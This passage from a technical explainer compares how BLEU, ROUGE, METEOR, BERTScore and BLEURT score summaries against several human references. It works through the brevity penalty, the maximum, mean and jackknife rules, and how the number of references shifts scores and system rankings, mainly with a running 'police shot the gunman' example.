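The disadvantage is that BLEU can also give credit for a combination that no writer would accept. The candidate "the gunman shot the armed man" takes its opening words from R1 or R2 and the rest from R3, which wrongly makes the gunman the shooter. Four of its five bigrams occur in some reference, a precision of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the correct "police shot the gunman". ROUGE-2 also scores the false sentence higher, with a pooled recall of 0.42 compared with 0.25 for the correct one, mainly because the false sentence copies a longer stretch of R3. Joining references therefore causes only part of the problem,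 and the rest comes from matching short strings of words.

### From precisions to a BLEU score

BLEU combines the precisions for n-grams of one to four words:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ_n w_n · ln p_n)

Each weight w_n is 1/4, so the exponential is the geometric mean of the four precisions, (p_1 · p_2 · p_3 · p_4)^(1/4). BP is the brevity penalty, explained below. If any precision is zero, the score is zero. The candidate "police shot the gunman" has precisions of 1, 2/3, 0 and 0, since none of its trigrams occurs in a reference, so its BLEU score is 0. If BLEU used only single words and bigrams, the score would be 0.82.

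Translation researchers meet this problem less often, because BLEU adds up the counts over a whole test set before dividing, and a large set nearly always contains some matching four-word strings. The problem is serious for a single short summary, so some programs smooth the score by replacing zero matches with a small number. One method counts half a match for the first n-gram length that has none and a quarter for the next. That would turn the trigram and four-gram precisions into 0.25 each and raise the score from 0 to 0.45. The false sentence about the gunman still scores higher, at 0.58, because it has four-word matches and needs no smoothing.

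Lin and Hovy saw a similar problem with a recall version of the formula, which they switched to because the human judges at DUC scored how much of a reference a summary covered. If a reference lists "United States, Japan, and Taiwan" and a candidate lists the same places with Taiwan before Japan, every word matches, but no trigram does once the program ignores "and", so the combined score is 0. The formula also favours long matches. If the reference uses "United States of America", a summary that does the same scores higher than one that uses "United States", although the shorter name is normally better in a summary.

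### The brevity penalty

Because precision alone favours short candidates, BLEU applies a penalty based on the candidate's length c and the reference length r:

BP = 1 if c > r

BP = exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

The one-word candidate "the" has a perfect unigram precision, but with a reference length of 4 its brevity penalty (BP) is exp(−3), or about 0.05. BP is 1 when the candidate length c equals the reference length r, and it lowers the score only when c is less than r.

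With several references, r could be any of several lengths, but the formula that Lin and Hovy print includes only one. The original BLEU program from IBM uses the length closest to the candidate's, and the shorter one if two are equally close. Other programs have used the shortest reference. The choice makes no difference in the running example, because the candidate and the shortest reference both have four words, so BP is 1 either way. Suppose instead that a candidate has eight words and its two references have five and nine. Using the closest length, nine, gives a BP of exp(−1/8), or 0.88, while using the shortest, five, gives no penalty. With the same matches, the candidate would score 12% lower in the IBM program than in one that uses the shortest reference.

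Under the closest-length rule, adding a reference can lower a BLEU score. The eight-word candidate has no brevity penalty with only the five-word reference, but it gets one when the nine-word reference is added. Adding a reference cannot lower the n-gram precisions, but if they stay the same, the penalty lowers the total score. This cannot happen under the shortest-length rule. For a whole test set, programs add up the candidate lengths and the chosen reference lengths before computing the penalty, so a long summary of one text can make up for a short summary of another.

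Lin and Hovy doubted that summaries should be penalized for being short. A translation much shorter than its references has probably lost something, but a summary that conveys the same content in fewer words is better, and they thought it should earn a bonus. They included a term for this bonus in their formula but set it to 1 in all their experiments, so it had no effect.

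## How do METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT handle several references?

ROUGE and BLEU give no credit for "officers" when every reference has "police". METEOR, BERTScore and BLEURT can give credit for different words with similar meanings, but none merges references as BLEU does. METEOR and BERTScore compare the candidate with one reference at a time and keep the best score, like option B in the ROUGE software. BLEURT accepts only one reference at a time, so the researcher has to decide how to combine the scores.

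### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005) designed METEOR to correct several weaknesses of BLEU, above all its lack of recall. BLEU checks a candidate against all references at once, which makes it unclear what recall should mean, since no good translation contains every word of four other translations. METEOR brings recall back by comparing the candidate with one reference at a time, so it produces a score for each reference and keeps the best one.

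The program first pairs up the words of the two texts, and each word can have at most one partner. By default it does this in three stages:

1. It pairs identical words.
2. It pairs words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer".
3. It pairs synonyms, meaning words that share at least one sense in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

Each stage matches only words that earlier stages left unpaired. The synonym stage ignores context, so "shot" in a report on a killing can match "snapshot".

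Words can often be paired in several ways. In Banerjee and Lavie's example, the candidate is "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference is "the president then spoke to the audience". Both contain "the" twice, so the candidate's first "the" could pair with either "the" in the reference. METEOR looks for the largest possible set of pairs and breaks ties by choosing the set with the fewest crossings, which are counted by writing one sentence above the other and drawing a line between each pair. Here, pairing the two occurrences of "the" in order gives no crossings, and swapping them gives seven.

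The program then computes unigram precision P and recall R from the pairs and combines them:

Fmean = 10 · P · R / (R + 9 · P)

This is an F-score with nine times as much weight on recall as on precision. To account for word order, the program groups the paired words into the smallest number of chunks, where a chunk is a run of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The more chunks, the larger the penalty:

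Penalty = 0.5 · (chunks / matched words)³

Score = Fmean · (1 − Penalty)

In the example, all six words of the candidate match words in the reference, so P is 1 and R is 6/7. Fmean is 0.870. There are two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", so the penalty is 0.5 · (2/6)³, or 0.019, and the score is 0.85.

With several references, the program repeats the calculation for each one. The table shows these calculations for the candidate "police shot the gunman" and the three references from the previous section, with only identical words counted as matches.

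| | Matches | P | R | Fmean | Chunks | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: police killed the gunman | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.64 |
| R2: the gunman was shot by police | 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| R3: officers shot the armed man | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The METEOR score is 0.64, which is the score against R1. ROUGE-1 F1 was highest against R2, but the METEOR score is lower there because of R2's length and word order. If the synonym list linked "police" and "officers", the score against R3 would rise from 0.38 to 0.60, because "police shot the" would then match "officers shot the" as a single chunk.

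The penalty removes at most half of Fmean, so it may only slightly lower the score of a candidate that reverses the meaning. Against the reference "police shot the gunman", the false candidate "the gunman shot police" matches every word in three chunks and scores 0.79, while the true candidate "police killed the gunman" scores 0.64.

METEOR's weight on recall also brings back the length problem. The 15-word candidate that joins R1, R2 and R3 has a precision of only 0.40 against R2, but its recall is 1 and its score is at least 0.85. "Police shot the gunman" gets 0.64, although it scored higher than the long candidate under pooled ROUGE-1 F1. This matters less in translation, where the source sentence largely fixes the length of the output. Researchers who use METEOR on summaries need a length limit almost as much as those who use ROUGE recall.

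To score a whole test set, Banerjee and Lavie take the best-matching reference for each sentence, compute precision, recall and the penalty from totals over all the sentences, and apply the same formula once instead of averaging the sentence scores.

Synonym lists also have limits. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the reference "people like foreign cars". METEOR scores the candidate "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". If only identical words count as matches, the formulas above give the first candidate 0.46 and the paraphrase 0.125, because the paraphrase's only match is "cars" and a single match gets the full penalty.

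Programs that compute METEOR also differ. *References Matter* used the implementation in NLTK, a Python library, whose default settings reproduce the 2005 formulas. According to Zhang and colleagues, METEOR 1.5, from 2014, weights content words differently from function words such as "the", and also weights matches by type. METEOR scores in different papers may therefore come from different formulas.

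### BERTScore

BERTScore replaces the word list with embeddings, the numbers a neural language model assigns to each word. A word's embedding depends on the sentence it appears in, so "shot" in a report on a killing gets a different embedding from "shot" in a text on photography. Some models split rare words into pieces, and BERTScore treats each piece as a word.

BERTScore measures how alike two words are by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Each word is then matched with the most similar word in the other text. For a reference with m words r_1 to r_m and a candidate with n words c_1 to c_n,

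Recall = (1/m) · Σ_i max_j cos(r_i, c_j)

Precision = (1/n) · Σ_j max_i cos(r_i, c_j)

and F1 combines the two in the usual way. The table shows how this works for "police shot the gunman" and R3, with invented similarities.

| Reference word | police | shot | the | gunman | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| officers | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| shot | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
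| the | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| armed | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| man | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Recall, the average of the highest value in each row, is 0.88. Precision, the average of the highest value in each column, is 0.91, and F1 is 0.90. The METEOR score for the same pair was 0.38.

Both "armed" and "man" match "gunman" here, which METEOR's one-partner rule would not allow. This lets BERTScore match a phrase with a single word, but it also leaves BERTScore without an equivalent of BLEU's clipping. If a candidate repeats a word, each copy can match the same reference word, so repetition may barely lower precision.

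BERTScore has no separate penalty for word order and relies on its embeddings, which reflect order only in part. Zhang and colleagues tested it on pairs of questions, some of which differ only by a swap, like "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, where 0.5 is chance. BERTScore's F1 reached 0.685, METEOR 0.532 and BLEU 0.527. On ordinary question pairs, without deliberate swaps, the figures were 0.761, 0.755 and 0.707. BERTScore is therefore better than the others at detecting swaps that change the meaning, but it still often misses them.

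#### Rare words

Users can give rare words more weight. The weight of a word w is its inverse document frequency (idf),

idf(w) = −log(share of reference texts that contain w)

so a word that occurs in every reference gets a weight of zero before smoothing. Zhang and colleagues found that idf helped on image captions but made little consistent difference in translation, and the software leaves it off by default.

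With several references per text, idf can give less weight to words that the writers share. Hugging Face's library, which many researchers use to run BERTScore, computes the weights over all references together. Suppose a dataset has 100 articles with ten references each. A name that all ten writers use for one article, and that occurs nowhere else, is in 10 of 1,000 references and gets a weight of ln(100), or 4.6. A word that only one writer uses gets ln(1,000), or 6.9. The shared name therefore gets a third less weight, whereas pooled ROUGE and the Pyramid method give more credit for what several writers share. Adding references also changes the weights, even for a candidate and reference that stay the same.

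#### The best score, taken three times

When there are several references, Zhang and colleagues compute BERTScore between the candidate and each reference and return the highest score. They needed this rule for image captions, where each image has about five references. Their software's documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *BERTScore*, describes the result as the score between the candidate and its "closest reference sentence".

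The code computes precision, recall and F1 for every reference and keeps the highest value of each, although that description suggests that all three come from one reference. The three values can therefore come from different references. Suppose a long reference gives a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.85, and a short one gives 0.86 and 0.94. Both have an F1 of 0.90. The code reports a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.94 and an F1 of 0.90, although a candidate with that precision and recall would have an F1 of 0.94.

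The F1 is sound because it is the true F1 against one of the references. Together, the precision and recall can look better than they are against any single reference, and the gap can grow as references vary more in length. A paper that uses several references should therefore compare systems on F1, or compute precision and recall for the reference with the best F1. *References Matter* reports F1.

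The choice between BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 can matter a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of 12 image captioning systems with the share of each system's captions that people judged at least as good as human ones. The Pearson correlation was 0.89 for recall, 0.32 for F1 and −0.11 for precision. For translation, they recommend F1 as the most reliable. They did not test summaries, so their results don't show which value to use for them.

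In the aac-metrics package for scoring audio captions, *Source code for aac_metrics.functional.bert_score_mrefs* takes the maximum score over the references by default but lets the user choose the mean or the minimum. The original BERTScore software added support for several references in version 0.3.1, but that support had a bug, which version 0.3.2 fixed.

#### Why every system scores about 90

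On the three datasets in *References Matter*, the four LLMs scored between 89.7 and 91.3 out of 100 on BERTScore. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but Zhang and colleagues observed that BERTScore values fall in a much narrower range, possibly because of how language models arrange embeddings. Even unrelated words have fairly similar embeddings, and each word is paired with its closest match, so no word contributes a zero.

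To make scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues measured the floor. They made a million pairs of randomly chosen sentences for each language and model, averaged the BERTScores of the pairs to get a baseline b, and rescaled:

Rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

The software doesn't rescale scores unless the user asks for it. In the documentation's one example, a raw F1 of 0.959 becomes 0.759, which implies a baseline of about 0.83. Before rescaling, two unrelated English sentences therefore score about 83 out of 100, and a perfect copy scores 100. The LLM scores of 89.7 to 90.1 on SummEval, which come from the same model and layer, would be about 39 to 41 after rescaling.

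All four LLMs also summarised the same articles competently, and each summary's score came from its closest reference, which left the scores little room to differ. Rescaling stretches every gap by a factor of about six, so the gap between the highest and lowest LLM on SummEval grows from 0.4 points to about 2.5. It cannot change the order of the systems or make a small difference more reliable.

The choice of language model changes the scores too. The software supports about 130 models, and its documentation recommends a newer one than the default for closer agreement with human ratings. It also prints a code that records the model, the layer, whether idf was used and the software version, but not how many references the user supplied. With the default model, the program cuts off any text after the first 510 tokens (words or pieces of words). This is rarely a problem for the references in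 SummEval and GUMSum, which average 43 and 52 tokens, but it can remove the end of a summary of a long report.

### BLEURT

BLEURT is a neural network that takes a reference and a candidate together as input and predicts the rating a person would give, without a matching rule. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained it in three steps.

BLEURT starts from BERT, which had already learned general patterns of English by filling gaps in large amounts of text. Its first round of training used 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by altering 1.8 million passages from Wikipedia. The alterations included replacing some words with BERT's guesses, translating passages into another language and back, and deleting words at random from about 30% of the results. For each pair, the network learned to predict nine automatic signals, including the pair's BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore values and whether one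 sentence logically follows from the other or contradicts it. The final round used human ratings of translations from WMT, a yearly machine translation contest, with about 5,400 ratings for the 2017 test and about 148,000 for the 2019 test.

For each pair, BERT produces a vector v that represents the two texts together. The predicted rating is

ŷ = W · v + b

where the matrix W and the number b are learned in training. Training on the ratings minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the human rating.

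The artificial pairs matter because systems keep improving, so a metric has to score better systems than those it learned from. Sellam and colleagues simulated this by training on mostly poor translations and testing on mostly good ones. Without the artificial pairs, BLEURT soon agreed with people less than BLEU did. With them, it stayed ahead of BLEU and BERTScore in all but the most extreme case, though every metric agreed with people less as the test translations improved. On the 2017 data, learning to predict BERTScore improved BLEURT, while learning to predict BLEU and ROUGE made it slightly worse.

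#### One reference at a time

BLEURT takes one reference and one candidate and returns one score, according to Google Research, which publishes the software. Neither the network nor the program can combine references. Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on descriptions generated from database entries, where some inputs had up to three references. They scored the candidate against each reference and reported the highest score, citing BERTScore as the precedent. *References Matter* also used the highest score for summaries.

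Taking the mean would be just as easy, and nothing in BLEURT's training favours one over the other. A paper that says only that it used BLEURT with five references therefore leaves the score undefined. Joining the references into one long text doesn't solve the problem, because BLEURT was trained to compare a candidate with one reference, and a candidate that matched one of the references perfectly would seem to omit most of the combined text.

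#### Summaries are outside its training

The people who rated most of BLEURT's training data judged how far a translation "adequately expresses the meaning of the reference". This suits translation, because the reference contains everything the translation should. But a good summary may leave out half of what a particular reference contains and include something else instead. The deleted words in the artificial pairs probably add to the problem, since they teach the network to treat an omission as a difference in meaning.

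According to Google Research, people's ratings of meaning were also closely related to how fluent the text was, and the artificial pairs make the two even harder to separate. A high BLEURT score for a summary can therefore partly reflect fluency. LLMs nearly always write fluently, so that part of the score is less useful for telling them apart.

Sellam and colleagues designed BLEURT to compare sentences and tested it on translations and descriptions of database entries, but not on summaries. Their results on the descriptions are the best available hint of how well it transfers to other tasks. When trained only on translation ratings, BLEURT did about as well on the descriptions as BERTScore, and it improved when they added ratings of descriptions to its training. Researchers could also train it on ratings of summaries. *References Matter* used the recommended version, BLEURT-20, without further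 training.

BLEURT's input limit can affect summaries more than sentences. According to older documentation preserved in GitHub's *bleurt zh*, BLEURT joins the candidate and the reference, adds three special tokens, and cuts whatever exceeds the limit. The default version in the Hugging Face library has a limit of 128 tokens, which leaves 125 for the two texts together. Two typical SummEval summaries fit, but two 100-word DUC summaries don't, so BLEURT scores only part of them. Hugging Face's warning message points users to a larger version with a limit of 512 tokens.

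The versions also use different scales, so their scores can't be compared, even with the same references. The older ones predict ratings that WMT standardised for each rater, so a score may be negative and has no fixed maximum. BLEURT-20 gives scores of roughly 0 for random text and 1 for a perfect match. If the user doesn't name a version, Google's own program uses a tiny test model that Google Research calls very inaccurate.

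### Paraphrases and different facts

Extra references give ROUGE and BLEU other wordings of the same fact, as well as other facts that a good summary could include. A metric that recognises paraphrases can account for different wordings with a single reference. In 2005, Banerjee and Lavie called METEOR's use of several references "weak" and added that better matching might reduce the need for them. Their tests show a modest gain from flexible matching. On translations from Arabic, with four references for each sentence, METEOR's correlation with human ratings of single sentences was 0.312 when it matched only identical words, 0.329 when it also matched stems and 0.347 when it matched synonyms as well. The gain might have been larger with one reference, because the four references already covered some of the variation in wording.

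*References Matter* found that METEOR and BLEURT rank systems more consistently than ROUGE does when researchers change a single reference. Flexible matching may also help explain this consistency.

Paraphrase matching cannot account for writers choosing different facts to include. Suppose one writer summarises a news report as "police shot the gunman" and another as "two hostages escaped unhurt". The candidate "officers killed the attacker" is a good paraphrase of the first summary, but even a metric that measured meaning perfectly should give it a low score against the second, because the two report different facts. If only the second summary is available as a reference, the candidate loses credit for a legitimate choice of what to report.

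In their factoid studies, Van Halteren and Teufel matched facts by hand, so differences in wording had no effect on their scores, yet rankings from two different single references still agreed poorly. Even a metric that recognized paraphrases as well as a person does would therefore rank single summaries unreliably with one reference. METEOR and BLEURT come from translation research, and Zhang and colleagues chose translation as their main test for BERTScore, so all three were built or tested mainly on translation, where most of the variation is in wording.

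BERTScore can also be high when two texts differ in content. Its documentation uses the example sentences "There are two bananas on the table" and "On the table are two apples". Their score will be high because nearly every word has an exact match and "bananas" and "apples" are both fruit, but one sentence must be wrong if they describe the same table. Similarly, two summaries that report different facts about the same event share many names and related words. BERTScore gives them partial credit for their common topic, which can be mistaken for agreement on the facts.

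More references improve the scoring of content only if the metric can use them together. Suppose one reference reports facts a and b, another reports c and d, and all four are equally important. A candidate with a and b matches the first reference completely, while a candidate with a and c matches half of each. Both candidates contain two of the four facts, but taking the best score over the references gives the first 1 and the second 0.5, even if the metric matches paraphrases perfectly.

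## What changes between the maximum, the mean and the jackknife?

Under the mean, the two candidates in that last example would tie at 0.5, because the one that matches the first reference completely scores 0 against the second, and the other scores 0.5 against both.

The jackknife leaves out each reference in turn, takes the best score among the rest, and averages these best scores. The result falls between the mean and the maximum. The table shows the results of all three rules for ROUGE-1 F1 scores against the references "police killed the gunman" (R1), "the gunman was shot by police" (R2) and "officers shot the armed man" (R3).

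| Candidate | R1 | R2 | R3 | Maximum | Mean | Jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| police shot the gunman | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 0.665 | 0.783 |
| police killed the gunman | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.222 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.867 |

The maximum and the jackknife give the higher score to "police killed the gunman", which copies R1. The mean gives the higher score to "police shot the gunman", which copies none of the references but shares more words with R2 and R3.

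### What a perfect score requires

Under the maximum, a candidate that copies any one reference scores 1, however little it resembles the others. This makes sense if every reference is a good summary, but van Halteren and Teufel found mistakes in some references, and a candidate that copied one of those would also score 1. Under the mean, matching one bad reference adds at most 1/M to the score, where M is the number of references.

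The mean reaches 1 only if the candidate scores 1 against every reference. For ROUGE-1 F1, this requires all the references to contain the same words the same number of times. Schluter (2017) concludes in *The limits of automatic summarisation according to ROUGE* that a score of 100% is impossible unless the references contain exactly the same n-grams. This holds for F-scores, or for recall with a length limit like the one in Schluter's experiments. Without a limit, a candidate that joins all the references gets perfect recall.

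The highest possible mean can be far below 1. If a candidate has n words, reference i has L_i words, and they share m_i words, then the F1 for that pair is 2 · m_i / (n + L_i), so

Mean F1 = (2/M) · Σ_i m_i / (n + L_i)

Each word in the candidate adds 1/(n + L_i) to the sum for every reference that contains it. In a four-word candidate, "the" adds 0.336, "police" and "gunman" add 0.225 each, "shot" adds 0.211 and "killed" adds 0.125. The best candidate of a given length therefore uses the words that add the most. Across all lengths, the highest possible average against these three references is 0.672, and reaching it takes the five words "police", "shot", "killed", "the" and "gunman", which don't make a sensible sentence. "Police shot the gunman" scores 0.665, which is within about 1% of the maximum even though it looks mediocre.

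It also follows from the formula that the mean favours content that several writers share. "Police shot the gunman" scores higher than any of the references, which average 0.607 (R1), 0.655 (R2) and 0.529 (R3) when each is scored against all three, including a perfect match with itself.

The same thing happens with real summaries. An abstract on LORIA's course page *UE 903 NLG* describes a method that picks sentences from the source articles according to how often their words occur in human summaries. On average, these extracts scored higher on ROUGE than the human summaries did.

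Schluter found a similar gap on DUC 2004, which has four references for each set of articles. One reference scored against the other three got 39.9 out of 100 on ROUGE-1 and 9.4 on ROUGE-2. A program that had access to the references and repeatedly added the source sentence with the best score for its length got 50.5 and 19.6.

Schluter also proved that finding the best extract is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case. In practice, the simple program did about as well as an exact solver, which scored 49.9 and 16.8. The simple program may have scored slightly higher because it could cut its last sentence to fit the length limit, while the solver had to use whole sentences.

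The human score, which Schluter calls "a sort of upper bound" for systems that write summaries in their own words, is better understood as a benchmark. A system can score higher by concentrating on the words that most references share, and the scores of the extracts show how much higher it is possible to go.

Low ceilings do little harm when researchers compare systems on the same texts and references, since every system faces the same limit, but they make scores from different datasets hard to compare. If the writers for one dataset disagree more than the writers for another, every system will score lower on the first dataset under the mean, even with equally good summaries. For one DUC 2004 topic, Schluter counted about 60 word stems to match in a single reference and 160 across all four. Of the 160, 136 could earn only partial credit, because the four writers did not all use them equally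 often.

Whether a score should favour shared content depends on what the references disagree about. If four writers report a death and only one reports the weather, a summary that leaves out the weather is probably better. But if the writers choose between equally important facts, the mean gives a lower score to a summary that consistently follows one writer's choices than to one that collects what the writers share. The maximum doesn't favour shared content in this way, which is its main advantage for summaries.

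### Why maximum scores rise with more references

Adding a reference can never lower the maximum, because the candidate keeps its old best score unless the new one is higher. The mean can rise or fall. If a candidate averages m over M references and scores s against a new one, its mean changes by (s − m)/(M + 1). Adding R3 to R1 and R2 lowers the mean of "police shot the gunman" from 0.775 to 0.665, while its maximum stays at 0.80.

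As a simple model of the rise, suppose that a candidate's scores against different references are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. With two references, the larger score equals the average of the two plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected value of μ. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, and the expected absolute value of a normal variable centred on zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Half the expected distance is therefore σ/√π, so the expected rise is about 0.56σ.

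With M references, the expected maximum is μ + e_M · σ, where

e_M = ∫ x · M · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(M−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. The table shows the effect on a candidate whose scores have a mean of 30 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 8 across references. The last column gives the standard error of the mean, σ/√M, which is how far the mean typically falls from 30 by chance.

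| References | e_M | Expected maximum | Expected mean | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30.0 | 30 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 34.5 | 30 | 5.7 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 38.2 | 30 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 42.3 | 30 | 2.5 |

With the maximum, the same candidate gains 12 points when the number of references goes from one to ten, so a system that scores 42 with ten references may be no better than one that scores 34 with two. The mean always estimates the candidate's average score against one reference by a randomly chosen writer, and adding references only makes that estimate more precise.

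Real scores are not normally distributed and can't exceed 100, so the figures are only a guide. But whatever the distribution, the best of five scores is on average higher than the best of two unless the scores are all equal. The number of references therefore affects comparisons between datasets. SummEval has 11 references per article and GUMSum has five, which under the normal model raises SummEval's maximum scores by 0.42 standard deviations relative to GUMSum's.

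The number of references can also change which system ranks first, because the maximum rises faster for systems with more variable scores. For example, a system that averages 27 with a standard deviation of 8 can overtake one that averages 30 with a standard deviation of 4 as references are added.

| References | A, expected maximum | B, expected maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
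| 4 | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| 10 | 36.2 | 39.3 |

System A leads with one or two references and system B leads with four or more, although neither system has changed. The reversal isn't necessarily a mistake. B's scores might vary across references because its summaries closely follow one writer's choice of facts, which the maximum is meant to reward. But they might also vary because its summaries happen to share long phrases with some references, and the maximum rewards both in the same way.

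### The jackknife formula

Statisticians use the name "jackknife" for a method of estimating the bias and error of a statistic. Lin borrowed only the step of leaving out one item at a time.

Let s1 be the candidate's highest score against any reference and s2 its second highest. Leaving out a reference changes the best score only if it is the reference that gave s1. In the other M − 1 cases the best score is still s1, and in that one case it is s2. The average is

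Jackknife = ((M − 1) · s1 + s2) / M = s1 − (s1 − s2) / M

For "police shot the gunman", s1 is 0.80, s2 is 0.75 and M is 3, so the jackknife gives 0.80 − 0.05/3, or 0.783. The third score, 0.444, could be anything from 0 to 0.75 without changing the result.

The formula has several consequences:

- With two references, the jackknife gives (s1 + s2)/2, which is the mean. A paper that reports a jackknifed maximum over two references has in fact reported the mean.
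- With many references, the jackknife is close to the maximum. A candidate that copies one of ten references and shares nothing with the other nine still gets 0.90.
- Adding a reference can't lower the jackknifed score, because s1 and s2 can only rise and the weight on s1 grows from (M − 1)/M to M/(M + 1).

The jackknife can rank two candidates in the opposite order from the maximum. If one candidate scores 0.60 and 0.20 against two references and another scores 0.55 and 0.50, the first wins under the maximum, but the second wins under the jackknife, by 0.525 to 0.40.

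Jackknifing a mean does not change it. Each score appears in M − 1 of the M averages with a weight of 1/(M − 1), so its total weight after the final averaging is 1/M, as in the ordinary mean. Pooled scores change only slightly, because references of different lengths carry different weights when one is missing. For "police shot the gunman", pooled ROUGE-1 recall is 0.6000 without the jackknife and 0.6003 with it.

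Each set in the jackknife contains M − 1 references, so if the references are interchangeable, a jackknifed maximum over M references has the same expected value as an ordinary maximum over M − 1. In the normal model, a jackknifed maximum over four references raises the expected score by 0.85 standard deviations, the same as an ordinary maximum over three, whereas an ordinary maximum over four raises it by 1.03.

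The mean, the jackknife and the maximum are all cases of one calculation, which finds the candidate's best score in every possible set of k references and averages the results. With k = 1 this is the mean, with k = M − 1 it is the jackknife, and with k = M it is the maximum. There is no need to list the sets, because the i-th highest of the M scores has a weight of C(M − i, k − 1) / C(M, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 5, a researcher could use all 11 SummEval references and still get an average maximum over five references, the number GUMSum has. This removes the effect of the number of references, but not other differences between the datasets.

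### Comparing systems with people

Lin used the jackknife to compare systems with people. The references are usually the only human summaries available, so measuring human performance means scoring each reference against the others. With M references, a human summary can therefore be scored against at most M − 1, one fewer than a system's summary can.

*An Introduction to DUC-2004*, by Over and Yen, reports this mismatch at DUC 2004, where NIST compared system summaries with four references and human summaries with three. Under the maximum, the extra reference favours the systems. In the normal model, the advantage is 1.03 − 0.85, or 0.18 standard deviations, which is about 1.5 points in the example with a standard deviation of 8. The jackknife removes this advantage by scoring the systems against three references at a time.

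The three references about the gunman show how this works. Each row of the table leaves out one reference and gives two scores, one for the candidate "police shot the gunman" and one for the reference left out. Each score is the higher of the two F1s against the remaining references.

| Reference left out | Candidate | Reference left out, scored as a summary |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| R2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
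| R3 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The comparison is fair only if the human scores aren't jackknifed again. If a program jackknifed every score, a human summary with three references would get the expected maximum of two scores, while a system with four would get the expected maximum of three. The systems' advantage would grow from 0.18 standard deviations without jackknifing to 0.28.

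Lin adds that researchers who only want to score systems against several references don't need the jackknife. In that case, it lowers the scores a little and makes them harder to compare with ordinary maximum scores, without making anything fairer. With the mean, equally good summaries by systems and people already have the same expected score, so comparing systems with people doesn't require the jackknife either.

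NIST used the jackknife with an average at DUC 2005. Dang reports in *Overview of DUC 2005* that 20 of the topics had nine human summaries and the other 30 had four. A jackknife produces one score for each reference left out, so each system had nine scores on some topics and four on others. If NIST had averaged each system's 300 scores directly, the topics with nine references would have made up 60% of the result but only 40% of the topics. NIST therefore averaged within each topic first. If it had used the jackknife with the maximum instead, the topics with nine references would also have produced higher scores than those with four, by 0.58 standard deviations in the normal model.

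All ten people had higher ROUGE-2 recall than all 32 automatic systems. Their scores, adjusted for the topics each person covered, ranged from 0.090 to 0.117, and the best system scored 0.073. NIST's judges, who rated how well each summary met the request for information, also rated every person significantly higher than every system. The ROUGE-2 difference between the best system and the lowest-scoring person was not statistically significant, which Dang attributes partly to a very cautious test.

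These results don't contradict Schluter's finding that extracts can outscore people. Unlike the DUC systems, the program in Schluter's experiment could use the references to choose its sentences.

### Does the ROUGE software use the jackknife?

Lin's 2004 paper says that the ROUGE package applies the jackknife to every score it computes. The paper's own tests used version 1.2.1. Other documents from the same period don't fit this easily:

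- Over and Yen list the settings NIST used with version 1.2.1 at DUC 2004. None of them concerns how the program combines references, and the slides do not mention a jackknife.
- Lin's slides for the July 2004 workshop where the paper appeared describe version 1.4.2 and leave the jackknife out.
- In the 2005 README, Lin calls the method of the versions before 1.5 the "model average" and never mentions the jackknife.

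The evidence clearly suggests that ROUGE 1.5.5 does not jackknife automatically. NIST's *DUC 2005 Task, Documents for Summarization, and Measures* gives the full command for running that version, with averaging switched on, then states that "jackknifing will be implemented" to compare human and system scores. NIST would not have needed to add this step if the program already performed it.

The official script's output confirms this for the default option, because it matches the pooled counts. With two references per document, any jackknife would have given the mean of the two separate scores instead.

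It is still unclear which procedure the earlier versions used. "Model average" might be a loose description of the last step of the jackknife, which averages M scores, or Lin's paper might describe a procedure that not every version used. This matters most for old results with three or four references, such as DUC 2001 and 2003. DUC 2002 had two references per text, so a jackknifed maximum and a plain average give the same scores.

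Programmers have interpreted ROUGE's handling of multiple references differently. The developer of a JavaScript version on npm calls the original paper ambiguous and uses the jackknife by default because it "feels more reasonable". The documentation of *easy rouge*, a Python version, describes the jackknife as the way ROUGE combines references and treats options A and B as a way to combine scores from several candidate summaries. But Lin's README applies both options to references.

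*SacreROUGE* (Deutsch and Roth, 2020), a software library for evaluating summaries, has separate commands for two uses of a metric. One scores a system's output to report in a paper. The other scores summaries from many systems and people to test how well the metric agrees with human judges, and it applies the jackknife when there are enough references. The library then adds "_jk" to the metric's name, because a jackknifed score isn't comparable with an ordinary one.

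## How much do scores and rankings change when the references change?

New references can change every score substantially without changing the ranking of systems. Suppose system A scores 40 and system B scores 35 against one reference set, and they score 30 and 25 against another. Both scores drop by ten points, but A still leads. The ranking changes only if the new references affect the two scores differently, for example if A drops to 30 and B to 32. Statisticians call this unequal effect an interaction between system and reference.

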